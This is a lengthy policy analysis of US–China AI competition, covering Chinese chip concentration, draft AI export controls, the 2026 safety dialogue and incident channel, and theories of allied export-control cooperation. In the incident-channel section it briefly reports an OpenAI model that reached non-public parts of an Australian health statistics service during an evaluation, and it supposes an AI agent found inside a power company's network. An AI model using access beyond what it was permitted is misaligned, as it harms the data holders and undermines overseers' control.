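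Xi criticized this duplication in July 2025, asking whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. Reuters reported the same month that many local centers were using only 20% to 30% of their capacity, and that the government planned a national network to sell the rest. Such a network would count as pooling for this test, though the government would have ordered it. Everlyn and colleagues dispute the common picture of empty Chinese data centers, and demand for AI has grown a great deal since July 2025, but busy data centers can still be run separately.

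The best estimate for a single large site comes from the research group Epoch AI. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate how much power Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, could supply to computers. It then uses Huawei's sales to infer which chips probably filled the buildings. It estimates that the site has about 105,000 of Huawei's 910C chips and 8,000 older 910Bs. Together they match the computing power of roughly 81,000 Nvidia H100s, a standard unit for comparing AI chips, with a 90% range of 36,000 to 141,000.

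Horinger is probably among the three largest AI data centers in China, but it has only about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. It used only about 11% of all the 910C chips sold by the end of March 2026.

Huawei had sold 907,000 of these chips by then. At 0.76 of an H100 each, they would equal about 690,000 H100s, or some 60% of Colossus 2. A Chinese developer would need more than all of them to train a model on the largest American scale. Scarcity gives China a strong reason to pool its chips, yet they remain scattered. Putting them all in one place wouldn't necessarily be wise, because it would matter more for training a single very large model than for serving many users, which a company can do from several sites.

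DeepSeek may soon have a larger site of its own. Hart describes a reported plan for one in Inner Mongolia with 160,000 of Huawei's newer Ascend 950DT chips. If DeepSeek keeps the chips for its own models, the plan would concentrate more chips in one company without making them available to competitors.

### Competing for customers and engineers

Chinese AI companies have competed fiercely on price. In May 2024, after DeepSeek released a cheap model, ByteDance priced its main Doubao model at 0.8 yuan per million input tokens. Within a week, Alibaba had cut the price of one model by 97% and Baidu had made two of its models free. During the Lunar New Year holiday of 2026, the companies went from cutting prices to paying to attract users. Alibaba announced a campaign worth 3 billion yuan for its Qwen app, and Tencent offered 1 billion yuan in cash gifts through its own app.

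Price wars can help the country as a whole if they get more people to use AI. But they also leave each company with less money for research, and several companies spend heavily to win the same customers, so price wars count as less cooperation in this test.

Chinese companies also compete for staff. Zhou Chang, who had led technical work on Alibaba's Qwen models, left for ByteDance in 2024, and Alibaba began arbitration over a non-compete clause. Luo Fuli, who had worked on DeepSeek's models, joined Xiaomi in 2025. Poaching can spread expertise that companies would rather keep, but Alibaba's legal action suggests that they are not deliberately pooling their talent.

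The state has been more concerned with keeping talent in the country. In early 2025, according to press reports, officials advised leading AI researchers and executives to avoid traveling to the United States, partly because they might reveal secrets. This advice helps keep knowledge from the United States but doesn't require anyone to share it within China.

### The draft export controls

On October 16, 2026, the government similarly proposed new export controls on 40 technologies. Of these, 23 concern AI models, agents (programs that carry out tasks with some independence), computing clusters and information processing (商务部, 2026). The draft would ban exports of 14 of the 40 and restrict the other 26. The list includes designs for AI chips with stacked parts (Global Times, *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*, 2026).

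A model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of three conditions, which 荣 (2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, sets out:

- its training took at least 10²⁶ calculations;
- it has at least two trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model;
- it ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

Foreigners could still use a restricted model through a website, an app or a programming interface. The controls would apply when a Chinese company sold the technology, licensed it abroad or installed the model on foreign servers. Companies have had to register planned transfers since the day of the announcement. DeepSeek and MiniMax had done so by October 22, according to *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

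In 央视新闻's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the ministry described the revision as routine and not aimed at any country. China has revised the list several times since 2001, so that description is partly true. But AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that Beijing sees the technologies as vital to its competition with Washington. Both accounts can be true, because a government can use a routine procedure for a strategic purpose.

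These rules would withhold benefits from outsiders, which is only half of parochial cooperation. They would not require Chinese companies to help one another. Baidu's ERNIE 5.0, for example, is a closed model above the two-trillion threshold. The draft rules could stop Baidu from licensing it to an American company, but they would not give Alibaba any more access to it.

The exemption for open technology could encourage more sharing. The controls don't apply to technology that companies have already made public, and future open-source releases would get almost automatic licenses. A company that wants to avoid the paperwork therefore has a reason to publish its model, though American developers could then use it too.

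The Manus case shows that the Chinese state will override a company's wishes. Manus developed an AI agent in China and moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for between $2 billion and $2.5 billion. Chinese agencies opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it would remain independent. 荣 argues that the case was a major cause of the new controls. The case is also evidence against a simple story of growing solidarity within China, because the owners of a promising Chinese company had tried to sell it to an American one.

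The ministry seems to have taken companies' interests into account. It says it consulted the main ones before publishing the draft. According to AsiaOne, Reuters reported in July that officials had talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.AI about limiting foreign access to China's most advanced models. The October draft does not restrict online access. The companies may have persuaded the government to restrict less, although the July discussions may have concerned a different measure.

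### Plans older than the chip controls

Several of the arrangements that look like a response to October 2022 were already in place or well under way:

- In 2006, a national science plan included 16 large projects. One was for high-end chips and basic software, and another was for chipmaking equipment.
- In 2015, the Made in China 2025 plan set a target of 70% self-sufficiency in core components and materials within ten years.
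- In 2017, the government published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. Later that year, it gave leading companies separate fields to develop, with Baidu responsible for self-driving cars, Alibaba for city management, Tencent for medical imaging and iFlytek for speech.
- In February 2022, it approved the last parts of "Eastern data, Western compute", a program to move computing work to inland regions. Horinger is one of its designated sites.

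The 2017 division of labor fits the within-bloc prediction especially poorly. The government was assigning roles to AI companies five years before the chip controls, and by 2024 the same companies were undercutting one another with similar chatbots. State direction may have strengthened in some parts of the chip industry, but it seems to have loosened in AI models.

But the rivalry began before October 2022. Jamestown dates the formal introduction of the modern whole-nation system to around 2019, when China feared losing access to foreign technology. 凤凰网 says many Chinese companies first understood how easily they could lose a supplier when Huawei was listed in May 2019. American pressure could therefore have caused some of the pooling that began before the chip controls. It poorly explains the 2006 plan, which came long before the AI rivalry.

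If rivalry was holding the Chinese effort together, that effort should have weakened after the truce of autumn 2025. Instead, the ban on foreign chips in state-funded data centers became public within days of the truce, and DeepSeek published its software for Ascend chips a year later. China's leaders may have regarded the truce as time to prepare for the next dispute, in which case they were responding more to the rivalry they expected than to current relations. Or they may have been following plans that a few months of better relations wouldn't change. The older campaigns make the second explanation more likely, but we can't rule out the first without knowing how long the leadership expected the truce to last.

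## Checking whether US–China safety talks have stalled

The truce of autumn 2025 doesn't seem to have changed China's plans for chips, but in May 2026 the Chinese and American governments began talking about the dangers of AI again, having stopped in November 2024. In September 2026 they announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents, which is more than they had agreed on before the gap. It is much less certain whether either one works yet.

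The table gives each official contact a score on the 0–5 scale for what it added.

| Date | Contact | What the two sides put in writing | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | Bletchley summit | A declaration by 28 countries and the EU | 3 |
| May 2024 | Geneva meeting | Separate summaries | 1 |
| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Matching sentences on nuclear weapons | 3 |
| December 2024 to April 2026 | None known | Nothing new | 0 |
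| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A plan for government talks, with no date | 1 |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | Matching commitments to a dialogue and an incident channel | 3 |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | A general sentence in China's account | 1 |

Keeping the score at 3 throughout the gap would be misleading, because officials weren't meeting and nobody was building on the Lima statement. A strict reading of the scale would still give a 3, since neither government withdrew the statement.

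### From Bletchley to Lima

The British government hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park on November 1 and 2, 2023. The American commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, and a Chinese vice-minister of science and technology, Wu Zhaohui, took part, and both countries signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". On the second day, a smaller group of governments, including the United States but not China, agreed to work with AI companies on testing new models before release. So even at the friendliest moment in the record, the practical work stayed within one bloc.

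Two weeks later, Biden and Xi met near San Francisco and agreed to hold government talks on AI, which took six months to arrange. On May 14, 2024, officials from the White House and the State Department met in Geneva with a delegation led by China's foreign ministry and discussed AI's risks and global governance, according to 央视新闻, the news service of China's state broadcaster. The two governments issued no joint text and never held a second round. In their separate summaries of the meeting, the Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on China's AI industry.

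In Lima that November, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that their countries should develop military AI prudently. Both governments published this in nearly the same words, so it counts as an agreed text even though nobody signed a joint document. The United States had made a similar nuclear commitment with Britain and France in 2022, so the new part was China's agreement. Neither side gave up much by agreeing, since no government is known to want a machine to decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

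### The gap

Biden left office two months after Lima, and there were no known official US–China talks on AI risk in 2025. At the next international AI summit, in Paris in February 2025, China signed the closing statement and the United States refused. When Trump and Xi met in South Korea in October 2025 to settle the trade truce, China's account of the meeting listed AI among the areas where the countries could cooperate, but months passed without any talks. In February 2026, at a conference in Spain on military AI, both governments declined to sign a declaration that 35 countries accepted.

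Trump went to Beijing in May 2026, the first visit to China by an American president since 2017. The White House's *Fact Sheet* of May 17 reports that he and Xi agreed to build "a constructive relationship of strategic stability". 央视新闻 adds that they agreed to start a government dialogue on AI. As far as is known, they set no date and named nobody to run it, so the Beijing visit scores only a 1. But Kevin Rudd, the head of the Asia Society, told the broadcaster that the incident channel announced in September came from an agreement in principle made in May.

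### What each government published in September

Officials did most of the negotiating the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent used trade talks with Chinese officials to press for an incident channel, according to *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026). China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held their first dialogue on AI under their trade consultation mechanism (*China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication*, Global Times, 2026).

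Diplomats and security officials ran the Geneva meeting, whereas the new talks began with the people who negotiate tariffs. This has some advantages, because the trade negotiators had already completed eight rounds of talks and report to leaders who want results from them. But a breakdown in the trade talks could now end the AI talks too.

Xi's visit was from September 23 to 25. The White House released its *Fact Sheet* (2026) on the results late on the last evening, and China published an eight-point list the next day, which 央视新闻 carried in full. The American wording below comes from Berkowitz and from Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*.

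| | White House | China's list |
|---|---|---|
| The dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They agreed to establish it |
| Its name | Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | AI dialogue |
| Its purpose | To exchange views on risks and benefits | To exchange views on risks and benefits |
| Next session | By November | In November |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For AI incidents |
| Meaning of "incident" | Not given | Not given |

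The two accounts match closely enough in substance to count as an agreed text. The oddest difference is the name for the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, and on September 29 Trump ordered the American government to stop recognizing the term "artificial intelligence". China's list uses "artificial intelligence" throughout, as does Xinhua's *Urgent: China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The difference is minor, but it shows that one government's account of what "both leaders agreed" can include things the other doesn't act on.

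AI was the seventh of China's eight points. According to the list, the two militaries would also sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthroughs in the results, but cites analysts who thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

### Why chips were missing

China's eight points don't mention chip controls. They do extend the results of the October 2025 trade talks in Kuala Lumpur, including Washington's suspension of a rule that had widened its export blacklist to cover subsidiaries of the companies on it. The two governments were therefore willing to bargain over some export restrictions, but they left chips out of the published deal.

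Neither has explained why. Most likely, including them would have prevented agreement on anything else. The Chinese delegation had used a meeting about AI risk in Geneva to complain about American restrictions, and the meeting produced no results. Washington sees better chips for China as a loss for the United States, but either country would give up little by warning the other about a runaway AI model, and the warning could spare both a crisis.

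Both sides also had less reason to bargain over chips than they might have had a year earlier. AsiaOne reported that Bessent said in November that Trump had taken a "very firm line" on what Nvidia could sell. Beijing was already steering its companies away from Nvidia's chips.

But the separation was only partial. In the same interview, Bessent called some Chinese models "dangerous", said attackers were using them in cyberattacks, and argued that the best defense was for American labs to stay ahead. On that view, the chip controls are themselves a safety measure, which China is unlikely to accept.

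### Did the November round take place?

On October 8, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry when the dialogue would first meet and whether senior officials would attend. The spokesperson, Mao Ning, told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to 华尔街见闻. That answer would make sense if the commerce ministry was running the talks, though it could also mean that nobody had decided.

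Bessent gave more detail in a speech in New York on November 10. He said that the Shenzhen summit would advance the dialogue and that the two sides expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). The governments still hadn't announced a separate date a week later, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The article also noted that China's public summary listed neither model testing nor human authority over important decisions, both of which Bessent expected to discuss.

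There was no known announcement by December 5 that the round had taken place. Officials may have met quietly, the governments may be counting the AI discussion at the Shenzhen summit as the promised exchange (which the American wording would allow), or they may have missed the deadline. The entry for this test is "no known round", and the dialogue doesn't yet score a 2 for scheduled meetings.

### Does the incident channel work?

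Accounts differ on whether the channel is already running. Rudd said in early October that he understood it was, but more than a month later Bessent said the two governments were still establishing it. Bessent is in a better position to know, but the two accounts would be compatible if officials had exchanged contact details and were still working out the procedure.

China's state broadcaster and several American commentators have compared the channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The United States and the Soviet Union signed the hotline agreement in June 1963 and had the line working by the end of August, about ten weeks later. By December 5, 2026, ten weeks had also passed since the September announcement. The 1963 agreement specified the cable route and the equipment at each end. No comparable document for the AI channel is public. EconoTimes found no details on who would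 staff it, what either side should report, or what should happen after an alert.

The threshold for an alert matters more than the equipment used to send it. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian health statistics service. OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. It isn't clear that Washington would have had to tell Beijing if the service had been Chinese.

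This vagueness could be dangerous. Suppose, for example, that Chinese engineers find an American AI agent inside a power company's network, and officials in Beijing think there is a 30% chance that somebody sent it on purpose. They also think there is an 80% chance that Washington would send an alert if it was an accident, and a 40% chance that it would send a false one if it was an attack.

- If an alert arrives, the chance that it was an attack falls from 30% to about 18%.
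- If no alert arrives, the chance rises to about 56%.

Having a channel makes silence look more suspicious. If Washington said nothing because it thought an intrusion too minor to report, Beijing could take its silence as a sign of guilt. An agreed threshold for reporting would fix this, because silence about a minor intrusion would no longer suggest guilt. Christopher LaRoche makes a similar point, without the numbers, in a *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* article that EconoTimes cites. He argues that without shared criteria, one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack.

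A channel also works only if somebody is willing to answer. In February 2023, after American forces shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defense minister refused a call from his American counterpart, although the two militaries had a telephone link for such occasions. The main test of the AI channel will be whether both governments use it when they are angry with each other. The channel doesn't score a 4 until there is some sign that it has carried at least a test message.

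### The military agreement nobody wrote down

Washington and Beijing were at odds over technology before the Shenzhen summit. On November 16, the day the Commerce Department tightened its chip controls, a reporter asked China's foreign ministry about a new American agreement with nine countries on AI supply chains. China News Service reported that the spokesperson objected to "closed and exclusive" circles in AI but said the two governments were still in contact about the leaders' meeting. The summit went ahead three days later.

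The next day, Bessent told the American channel CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI and that AI shouldn't carry out major military actions on its own. According to Sputnik, the Russian state news agency, Trump told reporters at the White House that he and Xi had agreed to draw up AI safety rules together.

China's account is more general. In Xinhua's report of the meeting, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi says the countries should communicate more to guard against security risks from AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". Trump mentions "super intelligence", farm products and energy as areas for cooperation. The report doesn't mention military decisions or joint rules, and neither government has published a text that does.

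Bessent may still have been describing a real agreement. Xi could have said something in the meeting that Chinese officials preferred not to publish, and a private text may exist. But an unwritten agreement is of limited use to the people who would have to carry it out, because a Chinese general writing rules for drones can't look up what Xi promised and an American official can't point to a published commitment that China has broken.

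It is also unclear what the agreement would require. "Involved" could mean that a person approves every strike, or only that a person switches the system on. 央视新闻 recounts a CNN report of an American patrol in which a chatbot wrongly identified a merchant ship as carrying nuclear material. The crew had begun preparing to board before an officer reread the report and found that an analyst had written it with the help of AI. Humans were involved throughout and still nearly acted on the mistake. The Pentagon already has a policy requiring "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, so Washington could keep a loosely worded promise without changing anything.

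The Lima statement covered only nuclear weapons, but both governments had published it. The claim from Shenzhen was broader, with weaker evidence. Nine months before Shenzhen, both governments also had the chance to sign a written declaration on military AI in Spain and did not, so it is reasonable to wait for a text before crediting them with an agreement.

### Scientists kept meeting

Scientists and retired officials have met more regularly than their governments. The best-known series is the International Dialogues on AI Safety, which brings together Chinese and Western researchers, including Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao. It met four times between October 2023 and July 2025, in England, Beijing, Venice and Shanghai. At the Beijing meeting in March 2024, participants proposed prohibiting any AI system from certain actions, such as copying or improving itself without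 human approval, or helping people build weapons of mass destruction.

The Shanghai meeting is the most informative for this test because it took place in the middle of the gap in official talks. Scored by the standard used for governments, the unofficial talks stayed at 3, since the group was still meeting and agreeing on texts. But its members come because they already worry about advanced AI, and they don't have to give up anything when they sign. Their agreement shows that experts in both countries can describe the danger the same way, but it is weak evidence of what Beijing or Washington would give up to reduce it.

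Other contacts are harder to assess. American and Chinese think tanks, including the Brookings Institution and a center at Tsinghua University, have discussed AI and national security since 2019. In 2023, researchers from American AI companies met Chinese experts privately in Geneva, and the meetings became public only in January 2024. Xinhua's *China, U.S. hold third Track 1.5 Dialogue in Beijing* (2026) reports a meeting in August 2026. Track 1.5 dialogues bring together officials and private experts, but it isn't clear that AI was on the agenda at this one.

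Some of these discussions now concern what the official dialogue should do. China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) covers one that Brookings held in October. EconoTimes reports that Kyle Chan, a Brookings fellow, has suggested that the governments begin by exchanging limited, non-sensitive technical information. He also warns that distrust could slow even this exchange.

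Better figures exist for joint research, but they cover AI in general rather than safety. Stanford University's AI Index found that the number of papers with both American and Chinese authors roughly quadrupled between 2010 and 2021. The number grew only 2.1% in 2021, the slowest rate of the period, so collaboration was already leveling off before the chip controls of October 2022. *Wired* counted 141 such papers among 5,290 at the 2025 meeting of NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, compared with 134 among 4,497 the year before. Their share fell from 3.0% to 2.7%. Joint research has grown more slowly than the field, but it has not collapsed. A study of safety papers alone might find something different, because governments have less reason to discourage joint work on safety.

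### Substance or display?

There is a decent case that the official talks are serious. The idea of a channel survived from May to September and became a commitment that both governments published. The American proposal addressed a specific problem that both countries have, AI incidents that threaten national security. Officials also raised it repeatedly in trade talks and speeches, which they would not have needed to do for a single photo opportunity. The plan for a military memorandum suggests that both sides also want to avoid accidental escalation outside AI.

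Trump's statements give one reason to think the cooperation was for show. In September, when he agreed to the alert system, he said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead (*US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026)). Two months later he announced joint safety rules. Both leaders also gained from appearing to cooperate, and could have done so even if no one ever staffed the channel. Trump called his Asian trip one of the most successful in American history, and Xi had an APEC summit to host.

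The two governments also want different things from the talks. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology director, wrote after the September deal that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On September 28, China's foreign ministry said it wanted a global system for governing AI with the United Nations at its center, according to Xinhua. Even before Xi's visit, Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) described the two countries as moving further apart in international meetings. A narrow channel between the two governments avoids this disagreement, but they would have to confront it if they negotiated broader rules.

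The incident channel seems to be a real project that may not be finished. The Shenzhen statements are closer to show, at least until somebody writes them down. Small administrative steps, such as naming an office on each side, publishing a date for the next round, or agreeing on a definition of an incident, would be stronger evidence that the talks are real than another summit would. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could announce any of these steps.

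### Did contact fall when rivalry rose?

The simple form of the cross-bloc prediction is that US–China safety talks should have stalled. The table compares the twelve months before each of four changes in rivalry with the twelve months after, counting only contact between the two governments.

| Change in rivalry | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Up: first chip controls, October 2022 | None known (0) | None known (0) |
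| Up: tighter chip controls, October 2023 | None known (0) | Geneva meeting (1) |
| Up: memory and tool controls, December 2024 | Geneva and Lima (3) | None known (0) |
| Down: trade truce, autumn 2025 | Lima (3) | Beijing and Washington agreements (3) |

The first comparison isn't evidence either way. The second counts against the prediction, and the third fits it but also coincides with a change of president. Including texts that many countries signed would weaken the prediction. The United States and China both endorsed a call for responsible military AI at The Hague in February 2023, four months after the first chip controls, and both signed the Bletchley Declaration two weeks after the second round of controls.

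The score doesn't change after the truce, because the Lima statement falls just inside the year before it. This result depends on the choice of dates. Moving the comparison six months later gives a rise from 0 to 3, and moving it six months earlier gives a fall from 3 to 0. Whatever date is chosen, the governments talked more about AI in 2026, after relations had improved, than during the tariff fight of 2025, which fits the simple prediction. But new chip controls by themselves haven't reliably stopped the talks. The latest ones, imposed three days before the Shenzhen summit, didn't stop that meeting, though it is too early to tell how they will affect the dialogue.

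So the simple form of the prediction has limited support. Safety talks stalled in 2025, but they didn't keep declining as the competition continued, and on paper they have now gone further than they had under Biden.

### Chips and safety compared

Under the conditional form of the prediction, rivalry should damage cooperation over chips more than cooperation against a shared danger. November 2026 looks like a good example. Washington made it harder for Chinese companies to rent advanced chips, and in the same week the US and Chinese leaders talked about keeping AI under human control.

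The second half of 2025, however, fits poorly with the idea that rivalry mainly damages the chip trade, since safety talks should then have recovered first. The Trump administration approved the H20 and H200 chip sales while there were no official safety talks. Washington eased its restrictions on chips, where its officials see a direct conflict of interest, about half a year before it agreed to discuss a danger the two countries share.

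Comparing what the two governments have and haven't agreed on AI safety gives the conditional form better support, because the split is roughly where the experiments would lead us to expect it. They have agreed that humans should control nuclear weapons, that they should exchange views, and that they should warn each other about accidents. None of these would change which country is ahead in AI. They haven't agreed to limit how capable their models become or to let each other's inspectors in, and Trump's stated reason for resisting guardrails was that America could lose its lead because of them.

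But differences in cost would produce much the same pattern. The measures that don't affect the race are also the cheap ones, and governments that weren't rivals might have started with them too. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need a safety measure that was expensive for both countries and gave neither an advantage, such as each paying to have its most advanced models tested to a common standard before release. Bessent has said the two sides expect to compare their testing methods, but they haven't yet said they would hold any model back because of the results.

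## Telling rivalry apart from American pressure and other causes

Japan and the Netherlands may have restricted exports of their best chipmaking tools in 2023 for reasons that had little to do with rivalry. An ally can follow Washington because it fears China, because it fears Washington, or because Washington has already made a sacrifice. It can refuse because it hopes other countries will impose the restrictions instead, or because one of its largest companies would lose sales. Scholars developed all these explanations before the chip controls of October 2022, so they didn't tailor the explanations to these events.

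### Coercion through control of key supplies

*Weaponised interdependence* (Farrell and Newman, 2019) explains how a government can gain power over other countries from the way companies have organized the world economy. It describes trade, finance and the internet as networks in which a newcomer tends to connect to the member with the most connections, because that is the easiest way to reach everyone else. Over time, a few members become hubs that the others can hardly avoid.

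A government can use a hub to collect information about what passes through it, which Farrell and Newman call the panopticon effect, or to cut somebody off from it, which they call the chokepoint effect. The government needs legal authority over the hub, and laws and agencies that let it give the hub orders. In their account, the United States could gather information from the internet without its allies' consent, but had no institutions for cutting another country off from it. The United States and its allies could do both with the messaging system that banks use to arrange international transfers, "so long as they agree".

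The chip industry fits this theory imperfectly because its clearest hub, ASML, answers to the Dutch government. Washington has leverage over ASML because the company's machines contain American technology. The theory mainly concerns power over adversaries, but a state can also use this power against its allies. Farrell and Newman open with the American sanctions on Iran in 2018, which threatened foreign companies with penalties and drew protests from European governments.

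If coercion explains the allies' behavior, they should restrict sales most where their companies depend most on American technology, whatever they think of China. Those companies should also try to replace American parts to escape the pressure. Something like this happened with satellites. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno 2025) reports that foreign buyers avoided American components because of export rules, and that American companies' share of the world market fell from 63% to 41% between 1998 and 2005.

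Lind and Mastanduno also have the most direct evidence that pressure influenced the Dutch. A former Biden administration official told them that the Netherlands agreed to limit its sales only "under significant duress", with "hammers in the background", meaning America's extraterritorial rules. This weakens the Dutch rule of 2023 as evidence of voluntary cooperation. But the account comes from one unnamed official, and it doesn't show that anyone explicitly threatened a penalty. There is no similar account of the talks with Japan.

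The pressure was more explicit in July 2024, when the Biden administration told allies it was considering its most severe trade restrictions if ASML and Tokyo Electron kept giving China access to advanced technology. About two months later, the Dutch extended their controls to ASML's older immersion machines.

### Free riding by small allies on a large one

Olson and Zeckhauser (1966), in *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, asked why the European members of NATO spent smaller shares of their income on defense than the United States did, although they were much closer to the Soviet army. They argued that forces which deter an attack on one ally usually protect the others too. Each government counts what its allies have already bought and stops buying defense when another unit would be worth less to it than the unit costs.

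They illustrate this with two countries, Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. In a version with invented numbers, a unit of defense costs 4. When *q* units are already in place, a little more defense is worth 24/*q* per unit to Big Atlantis and 12/*q* to Little Atlantis.

- Alone, Big Atlantis would buy 6 units and Little Atlantis 3.
- In an alliance, Big Atlantis still buys 6. More defense is then worth only 2 per unit to Little Atlantis, so it buys none.
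- The best total for the two together would be 9 units, where more defense is worth 4 per unit to them jointly.

The alliance therefore has too little defense, and the larger member pays for all of it. In practice, small allies usually contribute something, because free protection leaves them with more money and they spend part of it on defense.

Olson and Zeckhauser checked this on 14 NATO members in 1964. The United States spent 9% of its national product on defense and Luxembourg 1.7%. The countries' rankings by size and by share spent had a correlation of 0.49, where 1 would mean the same order and 0 no relation. Portugal was the main exception, a small country that spent 7.7%. It was fighting to keep Angola, so it got a benefit from its army that it didn't share with NATO. Without Portugal, the correlation would be about 0.73.

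If its allies have too few soldiers, the United States can recruit more of its own, but it can't make up for ASML's sales to China by restricting American companies further, because no American company makes immersion machines. An ally that keeps selling still benefits from any delay the American controls cause in China, so the theory predicts gaps in allied controls. It doesn't easily explain why two smaller allies gave up valuable sales in 2023.

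Low contributions are also ambiguous. *Lumpy Goods and Cheap Riders*, a critique written more than 20 years after the original article, says it was still unclear what calling America's allies free riders meant. One way to identify a free rider is to see what it does when the leader does less. If Big Atlantis cut its defense to 2 units, Little Atlantis, as a free rider, would buy 1 to bring the total to 3, whereas an ally that placed no value on the defense would do nothing.

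Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's chips in 2025, and no ally is known to have tightened its own controls to compensate. This is only weak evidence against free riding, because a Dutch restriction on lithography is a poor substitute for an American restriction on finished chips.

### A leader that pays first

In *Coercive cooperation* (1992), Martin asks how sanctions get international support when other countries have reason to free ride. Usually one government wants the sanctions most and takes the lead. It threatens countries that refuse to join, or offers them something for joining, and they have to decide whether to believe the threat or offer.

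Allies have more reason to believe a leading government whose sanctions cost its own companies a lot of business, because it would look foolish if it then let its allies take that business. Political scientists call the damage a government suffers by backing down in public an "audience cost". Working through an international organization can increase it.

Martin (1993), in *Credibility, Costs, and Institutions*, tested the idea on 99 cases of economic sanctions since 1945 and found that costly measures went with high levels of cooperation. But the costs may not have caused the cooperation, since a serious crisis might make the leader accept higher costs and also make its allies keener to help. Martin also points out that the data can't include cases where every country waited for another to lead and nobody imposed sanctions.

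An ally's willingness to join is also poor evidence that the controls are slowing China. Drezner (2000) cites at least four studies in which successful sanctions had the least cooperation among the countries imposing them.

Martin's theory includes coercion, but it also predicts when threats and promises will work. Allies should follow when the United States bears visible costs, and cooperate less when it makes exceptions for itself. The first prediction fits October 2022, when Washington restricted its own toolmakers before anybody else's, and the second fits 2026, when the Dutch were opposing new limits on ASML after Washington had allowed Nvidia to sell China better chips. Park argues that the administration's disagreements over Nvidia made its commitment less credible, and that Washington should offset the uneven costs its controls impose on allies.

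American institutions for working with allies have weakened too. CSIS's *New Momentum, Old Problems* reports that the Commerce Department's export control bureau has restricted travel to Wassenaar meetings, reduced its staff's contact with foreign governments, and lost officials who negotiated earlier deals. If Martin is right, these changes should make American promises harder to believe.

Servicing doesn't fit, because most allied companies carried on with it after American companies had made the visible sacrifice of stopping.

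### Voters, parliaments and companies

A government may also set export controls with its own voters and companies in mind. If so, it should be most willing to restrict sales when its companies have little to lose and voters favor a tough stance.

Domestic politics in Washington pushes the government to widen export controls. Lind and Mastanduno describe Republicans mocking the Biden administration's rules as too weak, and officials who would rather control too much than take the blame for a harmful sale. In the 1980s, similar caution led the Pentagon to insist on controlling personal computers that people could buy almost anywhere.

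In the Netherlands, commercial interest weighs against cooperation with Washington. By CSIS's count, ASML earned 27% of its 2025 revenue in China and about 16% in the United States. American tariffs on European goods and threats to invade a NATO ally have also made such cooperation less attractive to politicians. These grievances are unrelated to China, so they could have produced much of the 2026 revolt even if European governments had been as worried about China as before.

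American measures can also hurt allies indirectly. CSIS says American pressure was partly responsible for the Dutch decision to take control of Nexperia, the chip company whose exports China then blocked. In *The Nexperia Crisis Shows Why Export Controls Need Allied Coordination*, Tan (2026) concludes that unilateral controls leave allies to fend for themselves. A government that has been through this may resist new controls because it expects both lost sales and retaliation.

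Company interests explain the gaps in the Dutch controls better than they explain the controls themselves. ASML had nothing obvious to gain in 2023 from giving up Chinese customers for its best immersion machines.

### Does an outside threat unite Americans?

Rivalry could affect cooperation through domestic politics if a common enemy made Democrats and Republicans work together. Some commentators expect China to reunite Americans, as they believe the Soviet Union once did. Myrick tested this in three studies in *Do External Threats Unite or Divide?* (2021).

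The first used speeches in Congress about 30 countries that had triggered a total of 71 security crises for the United States between 1873 and 2015. A computer program predicted each speaker's party from the words alone. If its predictions were no better than chance, the two parties were talking about the country in much the same way. Crises barely changed the program's accuracy. The largest estimated drop was 1.2 percentage points, and it almost vanished once Myrick allowed for changes over time that affected every country. Crises in the first half of the twentieth century coincided with less partisan speech, but many recent ones coincided with more.

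For the second study, Myrick compared how Democrats and Republicans rated the president in Gallup polls. The gap between their ratings narrowed during crises but soon widened again. Elections and divisions among politicians explained far more of the change in the gap than crises did.

The third was an experiment in which 2,500 American adults read intelligence reports about threats from China. This didn't reduce hostility between supporters of the two parties. The two groups' views of China moved closer together when the information came from nonpartisan experts, but further apart when it came with a comment from a party politician.

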